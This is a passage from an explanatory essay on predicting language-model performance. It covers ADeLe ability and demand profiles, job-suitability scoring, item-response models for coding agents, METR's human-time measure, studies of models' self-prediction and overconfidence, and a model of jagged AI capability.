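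Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with levels defined by how rare success is among people. At level 2, a sample of about 100 people should have a 95 percent chance of including at least one who succeeds, and at level 3 the sample needs to be about 1,000. GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people (average rank correlation 0.86).

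Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues then estimated a model's ability on each scale. For natural science, they took the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science, plotted the model's success rate at each level, and fitted a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B.

Unlike a success rate, ability in this sense doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama-3.1-405B got 62 percent of those 3,785 questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its score to below 40 percent, but its ability would stay at 4.3.

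Comparing abilities with demands gives a rough prediction. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale. For more accurate predictions, the researchers trained a separate random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest learned from the 19 ratings of each question and the model's record of right and wrong answers.

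### How well it predicts

The researchers compared this program with two others that learned from the text of the questions. One was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, and the other was a random forest that used only the average meaning of the words. The table shows each program's AUC, averaged over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

| Basis for prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
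|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Text, read by a trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average meaning of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| The model's average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On familiar tasks, a random forest using the demand ratings predicted passes and failures no better than the trained Llama model, but it took four seconds to train for each language model, compared with 300 hours for Llama. On new benchmarks, the random forest was clearly better. Its predicted probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points compared with 12 for Llama.

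The program that used word meanings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks. Its AUC for GPT-4o was 0.40, where guessing would give 0.50. It had presumably learned which topics went with failure in the old benchmarks, and those patterns didn't hold in the new ones. So a long record of a model's successes and failures isn't enough for good predictions. Good predictions also require describing tasks in terms that still apply to new ones, and people don't do this when they judge an AI by how hard tasks are for humans overall.

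Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88 percent accuracy in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, including on unfamiliar tasks. That figure is probably the AUC rather than the share of correct predictions, since the AUCs for the two models on familiar tasks were 0.88 and 0.87. On new benchmarks they were 0.83 and 0.82, which is still good but means that many failures are not predicted.

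The method may also correct the common mistake of assuming that tests with the same label are equally demanding. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 percent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 percent on another, because the second demands much more. Someone who has heard only that a model reasons well therefore has little basis for predicting its score on either test. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) attributes the long dispute over whether AI can reason to such differences between tests.

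### Which ratings do the work

Few of the scales are essential. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report that using only the six most informative ratings usually lowers the AUC by 0.01 to 0.03. The most informative rating was for how much a question requires the solver to know the limits of its own knowledge, followed by the rating for how hard the answer is to guess.

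A program that used only guessability, unusualness and length also predicted fairly well. Some of the cues it used would be easy to teach, since a user can see at a glance whether a question is multiple choice. But this also means that part of its success comes from how people write benchmarks, and that part may not carry over to ordinary requests, which are rarely multiple choice.

No program could reach an AUC of 1 on these questions, because models sometimes guess right and many give different answers on different runs. The researchers also used language models to grade the answers and rate the demands, and any mistakes there look like unpredictable behavior. They argue that the models are therefore more predictable than their figures suggest.

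### Are stronger models harder to predict?

The 15 models differ widely in capability, so the results also bear on the capability explanation. These ten show the pattern:

| Model | Questions right | AUC on familiar tasks | AUC on new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 22% | 0.785 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 38% | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 46% | 0.820 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 65% | 0.860 | 0.804 |
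| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 68% | 0.870 | 0.818 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.811 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 | 0.826 |
| R1-distilled Qwen (7B) | 56% | 0.813 | 0.676 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.860 | 0.728 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.853 | 0.710 |

Among the Llama models, every gain in capability made the model easier to predict, on both familiar tasks and new benchmarks. GPT-4o was likewise easier to predict than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under the capability explanation, we would expect the opposite. Base rates can't account for the result, because predictability was measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on how often a model succeeds.

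The last three models, which reason at length before answering, were much harder to predict on new benchmarks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks contain too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. That can't be the whole reason, because the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was less capable than Llama 3.2 (90B), yet its AUC was 0.13 lower. Something about how these models work seems to matter more than how capable they are, though three models is a small sample.

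The random forest can't answer any of the questions itself. It depends on GPT-4o's ratings, which also worked for predicting the results of o1, a more capable model than GPT-4o. Predicting whether a system will pass a task evidently doesn't require being as good at the task as the system is.

### From exam questions to jobs

To use such profiles, an employer has to know what a job demands. Prunty and colleagues propose asking the people who do the job. They argue that workers are bad at predicting how an unfamiliar AI system will behave but good at saying what their own work requires, and that these requirements change more slowly than AI does.

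They profiled six AI systems on 18 abilities, using the ADeLe method with new scales for abilities such as memory, planning and communication. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their activities. A system's suitability for an activity is essentially the average of its abilities, weighted by importance.

Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting doesn't test whether a system meets the minimum that a task requires. If a job is 90 percent reasoning and 10 percent reading gauges, a system that reasons perfectly but can't read a gauge would score 90 percent and fail the job every time.

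The employees' answers also varied little between activities, since most activities relied on a similar core of abilities. If the weights are nearly the same for every activity, the scores will mostly show which system is best overall rather than which activities to give it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to try first, but not to replace a trial.

### Coding agents

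For coding agents, researchers can predict success on real programming tasks instead of exam questions. Running an agent on one standard benchmark costs $350 to $500, so developers would like to know in advance how hard a new task is. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used item response theory, the statistics of ability and difficulty that Dreyfuss and Raux used to model people's beliefs. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues give each its own ability:

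chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty))

With a model ability of 1, a scaffold ability of 0.5 and a task difficulty of 2, the chance of success is 38 percent. A scaffold ability of 1 would raise it to 50 percent.

Ordinary item response theory can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has tried. Ge and colleagues therefore trained a second program to estimate it from the task description, the existing code, the tests and the official solution. On all four benchmarks they studied, this method predicted success on new tasks significantly better than each agent's average success rate did.

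Their model gives each agent a single ability, as people seem to do when they judge ChatGPT, but it measures difficulty by how agents perform rather than by how people do. At least for programming, then, assuming a single ability may be a smaller mistake than assuming that the same tasks are hard for people and agents.

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) examines 45,769 programming tasks that one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted an average of 4.8 times each. A program trained on 54 simple measurements, such as the number of files in a project and the number of separate places that need a change, predicted success on new tasks with an AUC of 0.863. The most informative measurements were how scattered the necessary changes were and how large the project was. For tasks of medium difficulty, the wording of the request also mattered.

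The repeated attempts show how much of the model's behavior is random. It always passed 49.8 percent of the tasks, always failed 32.5 percent and had mixed results on 17.7 percent. The published average and spread of the success rates imply that an observer who knew the more common result for every task would be wrong on only 3 to 7 percent of attempts. That is probably an underestimate, because a model that passes a task nine times in ten will often pass it five times in a row. Even so, most of the variation in results is between tasks, and an observer could in principle learn it.

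Both coding studies used information that a user wouldn't have. Someone must solve the problem before anyone can know how scattered the changes are. The results are useful to benchmark designers, who have the solution, but they don't show that anyone could predict an agent's success this well from the request alone.

People and machines also seem to have trouble with many of the same things in large programming tasks, more than the examples of jaggedness would suggest. Al-Haque and Johnson chose several of the measurements because earlier research had found that when people write code, scattered changes are the most likely to introduce bugs.

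### How long a task takes a person

METR, which ran the trial of experienced developers, uses an even simpler measure, the time a skilled person needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 16 models released between 2019 and 2025 attempted each task eight times. The researchers fitted a line to the results:

average success rate = a − b × log(human time)

Under this formula, each doubling of the time a task takes humans lowers the success rate by the same number of percentage points. The formula accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in average success rates, so the time humans need is a very good guide to which software tasks are hard for language models in general.

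It predicts a single result less well, because averaging over 16 models and eight attempts hides how any one model differs from the rest. The models tended to solve the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73, but each could still fail tasks that the others solved.

Time may also predict success because longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a ten-step task 90 percent of the time, but a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. Longer tasks would be harder for almost any system that makes occasional mistakes, even if neither its thinking nor its mistakes resemble a person's.

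Human difficulty is a much poorer guide on exam questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared the results of 21 models with those of students on four exams. The rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models ranged from 0.13 on a medical licensing exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. On the medical exam, more than 90 percent of the models solved 70 percent of the questions that students found hardest and 76 percent of all the questions. Knowing that a question was hard for students was therefore almost no help in predicting whether models would solve it.

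Depending on the exam, only 0 to 1.3 percent of the questions that students found easiest were answered incorrectly by more than half of the models. Someone using human difficulty to predict the models' performance on these exams would therefore mostly err by underestimating them on hard questions.

The reason is probably the range of tasks, as it was for the school mathematics problems. Some of METR's tasks take people more than four hours, while nearly every model got many of the exam questions right. ADeLe's results fit this explanation. Its questions are much shorter than METR's longest tasks, and question length, which it measures by human completion time, was only the eighth most informative of its 19 ratings.

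### Do models know what they can do?

A model might predict its own results better than an outsider can. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models were generally no better at making this distinction, though successive Claude models did improve.

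The researchers had to switch off lengthy reasoning, because a model that reasons can solve the whole task before stating its confidence. So the results may not apply to models as people now use them. But in a second experiment on long programming tasks, reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their own success, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

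In another experiment, models were offered a series of nine contracts, each of which they could accept or decline. Each contract paid a dollar for solving a task and cost a dollar for failing, and the researchers chose tasks so that a model would fail half of them. Some models, including GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, learned from their failures and earned more, mostly by accepting fewer contracts. They improved little at telling good contracts from bad. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices made sense given their estimated chances of success, so the mistakes came from those estimates.

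Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), models overestimated their success on tasks in a computer terminal. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, the figures were 15 and 41. The models gave lower estimates for the harder tasks, but didn't lower them enough.

Li, Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that models can barely recognize their own limits. When models rated the difficulty of exam questions, the ratings predicted their own errors with an average AUC of only 0.56, and 0.67 for GPT-5. These low figures are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the researchers asked how hard each question was for students and gave the models the correct answer. A model that rated the questions perfectly for students would still predict its own errors badly if different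 questions were hard for it.

These results are better evidence that models are poor at predicting what people find hard. GPT-4.1's ratings came closest to the students' results, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5. The models' ratings were closer to each other than to the students' results. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its score by less than one percentage point.

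GPT-4o's ratings of how difficult questions would be for students predicted its own errors with an AUC of 0.60. In ADeLe, its ratings of what each question demands predicted its own results with an AUC of 0.88, after a program matched the ratings with its past results. The questions and the ratings were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o can describe a task well enough to predict its success but lacks information about how it has done on similar tasks. Chatbot users can also describe their tasks but usually lack that information.

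### When average quality rises

Knowing only a model's average quality is the situation that Gans analyzes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He pictures possible tasks as points along a line. The AI knows the right answers at some points, scattered at random, and has to estimate the answers in between. Its expected error at any point depends on the distances to the nearest known points on either side:

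expected error = (distance to the left × distance to the right) / length of the gap

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a long gap, but a user doesn't know where the gaps are.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 meters apart. The average gap is 5 meters, but 80 percent of the walk across is over 8-meter gaps, so the gap beneath a walker averages 6.8 meters during the crossing. A benchmark that counted every gap equally would make the AI look safer than it is in use, but one that sampled tasks the way users encounter them would not have this problem.

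The bridge also shows what happens as the AI improves. Suppose using the AI on a task is worth 1 minus the expected error, and not using it is worth 0. The average error in a gap is a sixth of its length, so the expected error on a random task is 1.13 and the user should not use the AI. If she could tell long gaps from short ones, she would use it only in the short ones and gain 0.13 per task on average.

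Doubling the number of supports reduces the gaps to 1 and 4 meters. The expected error falls to 0.57, and using the AI for everything gains 0.43 per task. Users no longer benefit from knowing where the gaps are, because the AI is now worth using even in the long ones. But the long gaps still contain 94 percent of the total error. As average quality rises, users have less reason to learn where a system fails, even though its failures remain just as concentrated. If a few tasks have much higher stakes than the rest, not knowing where the system fails could be harmful.

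The unchanged pattern follows from the assumption that new knowledge is equally likely to land anywhere. But developers also work on known failures, and the rapid progress on reading clocks and on elementary prompts suggests that some long gaps close faster than others. The user in the model also has no idea where the AI is reliable, whereas real users think they know, because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. A map of the gaps would have to correct these beliefs as well as supply missing information.

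### People and programs on the same tasks

No published study appears to have asked people and a statistical program to predict the same model's success on the same tasks. In their supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues review research on how well people predict language models, including Carlini's quiz and the survey by Vafa and colleagues, and mention no such comparison. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and language models predicted their own scores on trivia and similar questions. The models were typically at least as accurate as the people, but the people weren't predicting an AI's scores.

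Comparing results across studies is no substitute for testing people and prediction programs on the same problems. For example, nobody trained a program to predict ChatGPT's answers to the school mathematics problems, and such a program might have failed too.

A fair comparison would also have to give people the same information as the program. For questions from familiar tasks, ADeLe's program learned from about 14,500 graded answers by the model it was predicting, while most people in the experiments had seen a handful or none. Researchers could give one group of people a model's ability profile and the demand ratings of each question, another group a few dozen of the model's past answers, and a third group nothing. If the first group predicted nearly as well as the program and the others did not, people's errors would come mainly from mistaken beliefs about the model, which a better description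 can correct. If all three groups did badly, the program's advantage would come from combining more evidence than a person can keep in mind.
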